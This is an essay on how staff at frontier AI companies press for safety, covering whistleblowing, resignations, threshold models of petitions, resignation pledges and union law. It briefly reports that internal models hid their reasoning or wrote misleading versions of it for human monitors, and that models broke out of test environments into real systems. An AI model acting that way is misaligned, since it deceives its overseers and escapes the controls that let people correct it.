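In Britain, a 1998 law already protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, even if the danger breaks no law. It overrides contract terms that would prevent a protected report, which is one reason to doubt that Google could fully enforce its lifetime ban. But a worker who goes to the press has to meet stricter conditions than one who goes to a regulator. The law also doesn't protect criticism in general, so an engineer who says a military contract is immoral might not be protected.

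The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, another American law, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic recently listed on the stock market, so the Act might cover an engineer there who reported that the company had told investors a danger was under control when it knew otherwise.

These laws mainly help after an employer has retaliated. An engineer who loses a job may have to spend years on a legal claim. Winning would bring compensation or perhaps the job back, but it would not reverse the decision to release the model.

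### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026), Coxon said that OpenAI staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic staff understood the risks but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible.

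Coxon feared that competition would eventually push a careful company into accepting greater risks. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law or hiding a particular test result, and according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he did not think it was currently cutting corners on safety. He had no specific breach to report, so a whistleblower channel would have been of little use to him.

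Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Colleagues responded publicly. Coxon had written that many executives and senior researchers softened their language in the press but expressed fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". These replies may have been the most useful result of the resignation, because the public learned what senior safety staff at Anthropic thought.

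Within a day Senator Bernie Sanders had agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders already favoured regulating AI, so Coxon probably gave him an occasion to act rather than a new opinion. But when several insiders spoke out in February, the subject hardly registered in the White House and Congress, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). Between February and September, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into real computer systems, after which politicians were more likely to listen to a frightened researcher.

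It is harder to find anything the companies did because of Coxon. They had paused some of their work over the break-ins before he resigned. On the day of his announcement, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Sam Altman's promise to outside evaluators came four days later, but Anthropic had already made a similar one, so OpenAI had reasons other than Coxon to follow.

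A resignation can also lead to testimony before lawmakers. Saunders (2024), one of the Right to Warn signers, told a Senate committee that he had left OpenAI because he lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own. He supported two senators' proposal for an independent oversight body. Unlike an audience on X, the senators could question him and draft a law.

### Whether to quit or stay

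Coxon urged other researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to put their heads down. Some people who share his fears think they can do more good by staying.

Researchers who resign no longer need their employer's permission to give interviews, and they can go on to advise legislators or start independent research groups. Giving up a large salary makes their warnings more believable, and outsiders can confirm a resignation much more easily than they can see quiet resistance inside a company. But former employees' inside knowledge soon goes out of date, and they can no longer argue with the people making the decisions.

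The strongest argument for staying is that the company may replace a careful safety researcher with someone who cares less. If all the worried people leave, the least worried will make the decisions, as Hirschman's account of exit would predict. The argument is weaker for a researcher who makes models more capable, because staying means helping to build the thing they fear, and their only defense is that somebody else would build it anyway.

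People who favour quitting reply that companies can't always replace engineers quickly. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and that the company worries a great deal about losing them. The evidence from Widder and colleagues is mixed. One engineer whose company replaced him after he left thought he might have done better to stay and do the work badly. In another case, a client cancelled the project after a contractor resigned. A frontier model has a far larger team than most of the projects in that study, so one departure is less likely to stop it.

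Those who stay may also make the company look more responsible than it is. Liguori now describes her work on electricity grids as "building the nice face of the devil". A respected safety team can have the same effect if it persuades politicians that the company is handling the problem well. The team's best reply is that the reassurance is justified if its work makes the models safer. That reply is weak unless the team can point to launches it has changed or delayed.

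People can also change without noticing. An engineer whose friends, salary and shares all depend on one company has many reasons to decide that its latest compromise is reasonable. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees suggested rising to a leadership position to change things, but added that this meant being willing "to compromise your ideals quite heavily" along the way. Engineers can partly protect themselves by writing down in advance what would make them leave, though Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds suggests that engineers may be tempted to revise the list.

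An engineer could also stay but refuse to do work that seems wrong. If the company then fired the engineer, it would have to explain to its other staff why someone had lost their job for acting on conscience. This puts more pressure on managers than a private complaint, but they can avoid it by moving the engineer to something unimportant and carrying on with the project. One respondent in Widder and colleagues' survey, who moved to another project, said, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it."

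Hubinger and Marks criticised the race and kept their access. For a safety researcher with real influence, this is probably better than staying silent or resigning. But it requires an employer that tolerates public criticism, and Hubinger and Marks had an unusually large audience because Coxon had just quit. A researcher who mainly makes models more capable and has given up on persuading management has a much stronger case for leaving.

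### What staff believe, and who decides

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Researchers said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

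All of these sources are anonymous, which limits what the report can prove. Two dozen people are enough to show a serious argument inside the companies, and a reporter can compare their accounts. But the two workforces number in the thousands, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist, so nobody can tell from these accounts what share of employees agree. Some sources may also have been repeating the same story from a colleague. Outsiders cannot check the technical claims without the test results, and they cannot ask the sources how they know.

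The companies' replies support part of the report. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might hold back even when doing so was costly, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. These replies make it harder to dismiss the employees' worries as gossip, though they don't settle whether the models can be controlled.

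Executives and boards decide whether to train and release the models, whatever the employees believe. In Bovens's terms, an engineer can give a forum the information it needs to question a company, but is not the forum and usually cannot impose consequences. The exceptions in Widder and colleagues' study were people whom a project could not do without, or whose managers backed down when challenged. Few individual employees at a frontier developer are that hard to replace, which is why some staff have considered pledging to resign together.

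Information can still have consequences when it reaches someone able to act on it, but the engineer has little control over those consequences. Liguori resigned over military work. Within a few weeks Google had conceded her right to criticise the company, but it kept its Pentagon contract.

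## Staff letters, petitions and threats to leave together

A company can wait for one unhappy engineer to calm down or leave. It can't do this as easily with several hundred, because it needs most of them to keep working. Complaining in a large group also protects employees, since it is difficult for managers to move a whole department to dull projects. But the first few people to sign don't have this protection until many others join them.

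### Why one missing person can stop a protest

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each member of a group a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he thought the model also suited strikes, and it works just as well for a staff letter.

Suppose 100 employees are deciding whether to sign a letter criticising their company. One has a threshold of 0, meaning they will sign even if nobody else does. Another will sign once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to someone who is waiting for the other 99. The first signature leads to the second, those two lead to the third, and eventually all 100 sign.

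If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person with a threshold of 0 would still sign, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two names. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the letter would end up with one signature instead of 100.

In general, if *N* people have signed so far, the total after the next round is the number of people whose threshold is *N* or less. The letter stops gaining signatures when that total equals *N*. This happens only at 100 in the first office, but it also happens at 1 in the second, so the second letter stops at one signature. If one more person there had signed by mistake, everyone else would have followed.

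Granovetter concluded that we can't safely infer what people want from what a crowd does. Two almost identical groups can behave so differently that reporters would call one radicals and the other solid citizens with one troublemaker. A manager who takes a failed petition as a sign that staff are content may therefore be badly wrong.

Thresholds depend on what people stand to lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to strike before joining than tenured teachers would. Engineers at an AI company who are on work visas, or who would forfeit shares by leaving early, are in a similar position to the untenured teachers. Unlike Olson's free rider, who stays out however many others join, they would like to take part but are waiting until it is safe.

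### Promises that take effect at a set number

Organisers can try to recruit employees who would sign only if enough others did by collecting conditional promises. Each employee tells a trusted outsider, such as a law firm, "I will sign if at least 49 others do." The outsider checks that the person works at the company and keeps the name secret. If 50 people promise, the outsider releases all the names at once; otherwise, the employer never learns who was willing.

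This would work in the second office, where only one person signed when somebody had to go first. Everyone with a threshold of 49 or less can safely promise, and there are exactly 50 such people. Once they have signed, the person with a threshold of 50 signs too, and so on until all 100 have signed.

Choosing the number of signers is hard because organisers don't know anyone's threshold. A high number makes each signer safer, but organisers have to find more people. With exactly 50 willing employees and a target of 50, the plan fails if one of them never hears about it or doesn't trust the law firm. Callisto, an American nonprofit, uses a very low number for reports of sexual assault, contacting survivors once at least two have named the same person.

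### Pledges to resign

The signers of a conditional resignation pledge promise to leave their company if enough of them sign and the company then crosses a stated limit, for example by releasing a model it could not control in its own tests.

A threat to leave together restrains a company only if its managers believe it. Suppose a launch is worth $2 billion and losing the staff who signed would cost $5 billion. The company does better to launch if it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that they will leave.

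Managers have some reason to doubt that signers will resign. A court is unlikely to enforce the pledge, so it is as voluntary as the company's own safety policy. Each signer who resigns gives up a salary and perhaps millions of dollars in shares, but hardly changes the total number of departures. The free-rider problem, which the secret list had helped to solve, therefore returns when signers have to act on the pledge.

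An employer also has many ways to respond without giving in. It could argue that it has not crossed the limit the signers set, or approach that limit in steps that are each too small to resign over. It could offer the most valuable signers more money, or start hiring their replacements. The signers could ask an outsider to decide whether the company had crossed the limit, but the company could dispute the outsider's judgement. The limit is also difficult to choose, because nobody will believe that people would give up their jobs over one that is too mild, and the damage may be done before the company crosses one that is too extreme.

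A company that sincerely wants to keep its safety promises might welcome such a pledge, because it would make them harder to break. But if only one company's staff sign, that company is in the same bad position as the lone club member in the two-company game. A pledge would do much more good if staff at several companies made it together.

The threat also works only once, because people who leave lose whatever bargaining power they had with that employer. Staff have left together on a large scale once, when a group of senior researchers quit OpenAI over its approach to safety and founded Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls this the most important personnel event in frontier AI. Anthropic did a great deal of safety research, but it also gave OpenAI another competitor to race against.

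### Five cases

The table summarises the best-known letters and petitions by staff at frontier AI companies.

| Case | Demand | Signatures | Response | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | End a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon | 3,000 in April, about 5,000 by May | Google did not renew the contract, and promised not to develop AI for weapons | Google dropped the weapons promise in February 2025 |
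| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Sam Altman and replace the board | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Altman returned within five days | Altman still runs the company |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance or autonomous killing | More than 200 on 26 February, nearly 900 by 10 March | Both companies signed deals allowing any lawful use | OpenAI said it would renegotiate parts of its deal |
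| Google letter on classified work, April 2026 | Refuse all classified military work | More than 600, later about 1,000 | Google signed the deal and defended it to staff | Google kept the contract |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government should support ways to slow AI development | 1,134 on the first day, 1,224 a day later | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Both companies are on record as wanting a way to slow down |

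The most successful staff campaign was at OpenAI, where employees opposed the board that was supposed to oversee the company's management.

### OpenAI's staff against its board

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission rather than to investors. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and told the staff very little else.

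Three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. The company announced Altman's return late on 21 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

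The threat was believable because employees had little to lose by carrying it out. Microsoft had publicly offered jobs to anyone who left, so signers did not risk unemployment. Staying without Altman seemed likely to lose them money, since they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion and his dismissal had put that deal in doubt. Some of the later signers may have joined mainly because nearly everyone else had. We therefore can't infer from the signatures how many people felt strongly about Altman.

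In Bovens's terms, the board was a forum that imposed a consequence, and the staff reversed it. The staff had an arguable case, because the directors would not explain a decision that could have destroyed the company. But the largest threat to resign in the industry's history weakened the one body with the power to dismiss the chief executive, which counts against the hope that organised staff will make AI companies more careful. *Pathways to AGI* interprets the crisis as a clash between fast commercialisation, which Altman supported, and a more cautious approach. It argues that the crisis scattered OpenAI's safety leaders among its competitors. Jan Leike, who led work on controlling very advanced AI, went to Anthropic in 2024.

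### How Google's staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

Google's part in Project Maven became public in March 2018. By April, 3,000 employees had signed a letter against it, and in June the company announced it would not renew the contract (Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). Several people resigned in protest. In October, Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud computing contract.

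A smaller protest that year may better show where staff power comes from. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) lists a refusal by nine influential engineers in Google's cloud division to build an "air gap", a security feature that cuts a system off from outside networks. The feature would have helped Google win sensitive military work. Google reportedly postponed it, and nine people were enough to bring this about because the company needed those particular engineers.

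The Maven campaign ended Google's involvement in the project, but the Pentagon continued it with other contractors, including Palantir. The campaign also won a published promise that Google would not develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Because that promise was a voluntary safety practice, the campaigners had no way to enforce it when Google removed it in February 2025.

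In April 2026 Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors or vice presidents, wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google could not monitor what its models did on networks cut off from the outside, which would leave "trust us" as the only guardrail, in the words of The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

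The Google workers' letter came very late. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* notes that, just as the letter appeared, a media report said Google and the Pentagon had already reached an agreement. Google went ahead and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. According to a legal expert she interviewed, Google has to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

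About 5,000 people signed the Maven letter, nearly 6% of the roughly 85,000 then employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By early May, about 1,000 had signed the 2026 letter, or about 0.5% of nearly 200,000 employees. The lower share doesn't necessarily mean staff cared less. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the deal, because Google had never clearly announced it.

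### Letting rivals' staff see where they stand

Two months earlier, employees had tried to organise across company lines. The Pentagon wanted Google and OpenAI to accept terms that Anthropic had refused. "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter, accused the Pentagon of playing on each company's fear that a rival would accept first. The letter argued, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, that this could succeed only while staff did not know one another's positions. It was meant to create "shared understanding and solidarity", according to an extract posted by Reece (2026) in *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*.

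Granovetter's problem applies here to companies as well as people, since each company might refuse if it were sure the others would too. The organisers, who did not work for any AI company, checked that every signer was a current employee but let signers keep their names private. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports that about half kept their names private. According to The Decoder, more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

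The letter seemed to be working when Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But OpenAI then signed a deal with the Pentagon that allowed all lawful uses. Staff protested, some customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

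The protest may have won better terms. Legal experts told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, which Google's lacked. Google faced much less public anger over its deal. This is weak evidence that pressure made the difference, though, because OpenAI has published only part of its contract, and the rest could undermine the guarantee.

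Employees of different companies continued to support each other after the demand had ended. Fortune (2026) reported in March that employees of rival companies had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. They filed it in a personal capacity, so it required nothing of their employers.

### Was "Pacing the Frontier" staff pressure?

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that staff published on 28 July 2026, has the most impressive list of signatories. It argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun human control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace that research.

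The AI workers who signed the statement do not ask their employers for anything. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that it does not call on any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the option of one later.

Senior leaders also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, which makes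 it hard to describe the statement as pressure on that company.

The signatures support this reading. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the list, saved on the first day. Of the 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Only about 50 OpenAI staff had signed "We Will Not Be Divided" by the day after Axios first reported it. Signing is much safer when the boss has signed, or at least approves. Even so, 267 of the 1,134, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

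Some signers wanted more than their companies did. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. He also valued the statement because it would help establish *common knowledge*, meaning that people know something and know that the others know it. For example, a researcher who privately favours slowing down learns from the list of signers that a rival's chief scientist is worried too.

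"Pacing the Frontier" is therefore mostly companies and their staff asking a government to act, though this is still collective political action. The request also makes sense in the two-company game, where both players would gain from a penalty that applied to both. The companies gave up nothing by signing, and OpenAI's decision to start training a stronger model a month later was consistent with the statement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not think any lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wrote this around the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

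The statement could still restrict the companies later. If Congress considered a bill to slow automated research, a company that had endorsed the idea would be embarrassed to lobby against the bill.

### What larger collections of cases add

Famous campaigns are a biased sample because people remember the victories. Belfield looked at activism by AI researchers and other staff between 2013 and 2019 and found several successes, including the Maven campaign. In another success, 50 academics announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over suspected work on autonomous weapons, and the university soon said it would not do such work. Belfield attributed these successes to a strong shared culture and the shortage of people with AI skills. But Belfield meant the examples to illustrate activism rather than represent all of it, so they can't be used to estimate how often it works.

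Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched more systematically, using news archives, organisers and other sources. They found over 300 collective actions in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020, of which 25 involved AI. Ten of these opposed particular contracts. The number of participants ranged from the nine engineers at Google to about 5,000 people in the action against Maven.

Many of these actions achieved much less than the staff asked for. In 2019, 290 Microsoft employees called on the company to cancel a $479 million contract to supply headsets to the US Army, and Microsoft kept it. In 2020, other employees asked it to end its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored the request but restricted police use of its facial recognition software the following month. Protests against police violence were then happening across the United States, so the restriction can't be attributed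 to staff pressure alone.

Their collection includes only actions that reached the news, mostly in English, so petitions that ended quietly inside a company would be missing. Seven American companies account for 58% of the wider archive. Tan and Nedzhvetskaya started that archive in *Collective Action In Tech* (2020), and it had grown to 506 actions by March 2023. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (2025) includes a count of actions at Google and Microsoft up to March 2025, based on major American newspapers. Such counts show how much activism reporters noticed, but they don't measure what it achieved.

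*No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) is the best source of evidence on when staff activism succeeds. It compares cases to find which combinations of conditions went with a company fixing a harm. Workers with expertise or a strong position in the job market were more likely to get results than those with neither, who had to turn to law or regulation. Delivery drivers and the people who label training data may suffer most directly from an AI system, but a company can replace them easily. Staff activism therefore gives the most influence to well-paid researchers, whose worries may differ from everybody else's.

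### When staff have leverage, and how they lose it

Belfield used five factors from research on unions to judge how much bargaining power AI staff had in 2020:

1. The product needed constant maintenance, and companies that sold to the public feared bad publicity.
2. The structure of bargaining favoured employers, since few staff belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.
3. Companies depended on skilled people who were hard to replace.
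4. Demand for AI specialists exceeded supply.
5. Staff seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had quit over a product they thought might harm society, against 5% of all technology workers.

Some of these advantages have shrunk. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened staff, and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. She also said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In Granovetter's terms, this makes it harder for staff to see how many others have acted. Military customers are also much less sensitive to bad publicity than the public is.

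In 2018 Google could drop Maven with little harm to the rest of its business. By 2026 several competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic was in court after refusing them. Google could tell its staff that meeting their demands would lose it business and might bring legal trouble. Staff can put pressure on a company's decisions, but pressure from rivals and governments is sometimes stronger.

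Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia, is more hopeful in *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too* (2026). Andrias argues that engineers who build generative AI are costly to hire and train, difficult to replace, and better informed than regulators. The two views can be reconciled, because an engineer on an ordinary Google product has probably lost leverage since 2018, while a researcher who knows how to train the next Gemini may have gained some.

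The bargaining power staff get from threatening to leave together may not last. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. If AI takes over the research as well, staff will lose that power at about the time when many of them expect the danger to be greatest. For a while, the few people who can still check the AI's work might become more important, but a threat to leave would then depend on a very small group agreeing with one another.

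Employers can also fire staff who protest. In 2019 Google dismissed several employees who had campaigned against its work with US Customs and Border Protection. OnLabor reports that the acting head of the federal labour board later said the company had "arguably violated" the law in three of the cases. Amazon fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa after they publicly criticised its environmental record and its handling of Covid-19. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel. Google said the protesters had disrupted other people's work. An employer has a stronger case against people who occupy an office than against people who sign a letter.

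A company doesn't have to fire many people to discourage the rest. In the office of 100, if the company fires the one person whose threshold is 1, the next letter will stop at a single signature. But dismissals can also make others angry enough to act sooner. In 2020, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on language models. Google staff and outside researchers organised several protests in response.

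Protests at Microsoft in 2025 had similarly mixed results. In August the company fired four employees after protests over its work for the Israeli military, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. In September it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit. Microsoft credited reporting by The Guardian, which had revealed that the unit was using the company's cloud to store huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. The protesters had demanded far more, and the fired employees did not get their jobs back.

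Some staff respond to such defeats by looking for more lasting power. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that staff who took part in activism on social issues were more likely to organise over pay and conditions at the same company six months to a year later. The campaigns created solidarity among colleagues and conflict with management. Emily Mazo told Tech Policy Press that most people who had protested over social issues were punished or ignored.

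## Unions: recognition, bargaining and strikes

A company can reject a petition and do nothing more, but its duty to negotiate with a union that has won the legal right to bargain normally lasts as long as staff support the union. That duty covers only certain subjects, though, and neither American nor British law includes the safety of the company's products among them.

### How American staff win the right to bargain

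The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is the main federal statute on collective action by employees, and its broadest protection applies even to workers without a union. *Protected concerted activity* is joint action over working conditions for which US labour law forbids an employer to punish employees. In 1959 seven non-union machinists walked out of a Baltimore workshop because it was too cold to work in, and the company fired them. The Supreme Court ruled in 1962 that the dismissals were illegal.

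But the action has to concern the employees' own working lives. In 1953 the Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes. The technicians were in a labour dispute with the station, but the leaflets did not mention it, so the Court treated the leafleting simply as disloyalty. Engineers who warn the public that their company's new model is dangerous could also lose their protection. They would be safer if they tied the warning to their own work, for example by complaining that managers press them to sign off tests they have not finished.

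To win bargaining rights, staff usually go through four steps:

1. Organisers collect signatures from at least 30% of the staff they want the union to represent, and petition the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency.
2. The board decides which jobs belong in the group, called the *bargaining unit*, unless the two sides agree on it.
3. Staff in the unit vote in a secret ballot, and the union wins if it gets more than half of the votes cast.
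4. The board certifies the union, and the employer must then bargain with it in good faith.

An employer can recognise a union voluntarily, without a ballot, once most of the bargaining unit has signed up. Few technology employers have had to consider this. According to Steinhorn, only 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% of other workers.

An employer bargaining in good faith must meet the union, discuss its proposals seriously and give it information relevant to the talks, but does not have to agree to the proposals. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can generally impose its last offer. The right to information may matter more to AI staff than to most workers, since a union could ask for records that managers would never show to the signers of a petition. But it could insist only on records related to the subjects of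 bargaining.

### Who may join, and what they may bargain over

The Act does not protect supervisors, and an employer need not bargain with a union on their behalf. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this excludes nearly anyone who leads a research team. One commenter replied that the test is narrower. A supervisor must have powers such as hiring, firing, disciplining or directing other people, and must use independent judgement in exercising them. A researcher who only coordinates colleagues' experiments might therefore qualify for the union, while one who decides whether to fire them would not. Courts also exclude managers who help set company policy. Together, these rules could exclude many of the senior people whose warnings have been most influential, such as the heads of safety teams.

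Employers must bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". The Supreme Court limited this phrase in 1981, in a case about a cleaning company that had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on the cleaners, such as severance pay, but not over ending the contract, because that was a decision about the scope of its business.

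A company may choose to discuss its business strategy with a union and sign an agreement about it. The union cannot force it to do either, and cannot lawfully hold up the rest of the negotiations until the company gives way. The LessWrong post's conclusion that a union cannot negotiate over business strategy is therefore slightly too strong.

The table applies the American rules, and the British ones described below, to demands that AI staff might make.

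| Demand | United States | United Kingdom, under statutory recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay or shorter hours | Employer must bargain | Employer must bargain |
| No dismissal without a good reason | Employer must bargain | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it |
| A personal right to refuse certain projects | Unclear | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it |
| A veto over a model release or a military contract | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it | Only if the employer agrees to discuss it |

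An American union's most promising demands are those that protect workers rather than control products. Union contracts typically bar dismissal without good reason, and that protection would make it safer for an engineer to report a danger that no whistleblower law covers.

If talks fail, staff can strike, but under the 1938 US Supreme Court decision *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, a company may hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. The strikers are not formally dismissed, and the company must offer them suitable jobs as these come up, but this may take years. Staff who strike because the employer has broken labour law can have their old jobs back when the strike ends.

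### The British route

In Britain, *statutory recognition* is the procedure by which the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, can require an employer to bargain with a union that has enough support. The union must first ask the employer to recognise it voluntarily, and can apply to the committee if the employer refuses or the talks fail.

The union has to show that at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit are members. Until April 2026 it also had to show that most of the unit would probably favour recognition, which usually meant collecting a petition. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed that requirement. It also allows ministers to lower the 10% threshold to as little as 2%, according to Penningtons' *Trade union law changes from April 2026*.

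The committee then decides the bargaining unit if the two sides can't agree on one. They may disagree because the employer wants a unit in which the union is weaker. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reached this stage in October. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the two sides could not agree how to treat managers, so the committee scheduled a hearing and expected to decide about three weeks later.

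The union must then show that it has enough support. If most of the unit already belong to the union, the committee can order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise staff vote. A union used to need both a majority of the votes and the support of 40% of everyone in the unit, but now it needs only a majority of the votes, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*.

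Suppose a unit has 1,200 people and 601 of them vote. The union now wins with 301 votes, but under the old rule it would have needed 480, or 40% of the unit. An employer could then defeat a union by discouraging its supporters from voting, because abstentions made the 40% harder to reach. Abstentions now have no effect on the result. The employer can't dilute the vote by hiring either, because staff who join after the committee receives the application don't count, according to Thompsons' *Trade union rights*.

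A union that wins recognition gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, according to the official *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*. The two sides can also bargain over anything else they both want to discuss. If the employer won't agree on how to conduct the talks, the committee can impose a method.

Strikers have somewhat more protection in Britain than in America. The union must ballot its members and give the employer 10 days' notice, and according to the TUC, the federation of British unions, a vote for action now stays valid for 12 months. Dismissing someone for joining a lawful strike counts as unfair dismissal. But a strike is lawful only if it is mainly about matters such as the terms of people's jobs, and an old case about football shows how this limit could cause difficulty for AI staff.

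In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was a political protest and not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the answer might have been different if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. Five years later a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, warned unions against dressing up unrelated causes as demands about contract terms. A strike to make Google cancel a military contract looks like the BBC protest. Workers who went on strike for a personal right not to work on that contract would have a better chance of showing that theirs was a trade dispute, but the outcome would be uncertain.

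### The drive at Google DeepMind

The campaign at Google DeepMind began in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. In the spring of 2026, staff who belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the wider workforce had not voted, so the figure is weak evidence of how many of DeepMind's staff want a union.

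On 5 May that union and Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, asked the company to recognise them jointly. Computer Weekly reported that their letter gave management 10 working days to agree or take another step, such as mediated talks. The staff wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI. They also wanted an ethics body and the right for individuals to refuse projects, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

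Google DeepMind said on 20 May that it had declined to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" but had offered talks through a public mediation service, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The union described the same news as a historic first, since no frontier developer had held talks on recognition before.

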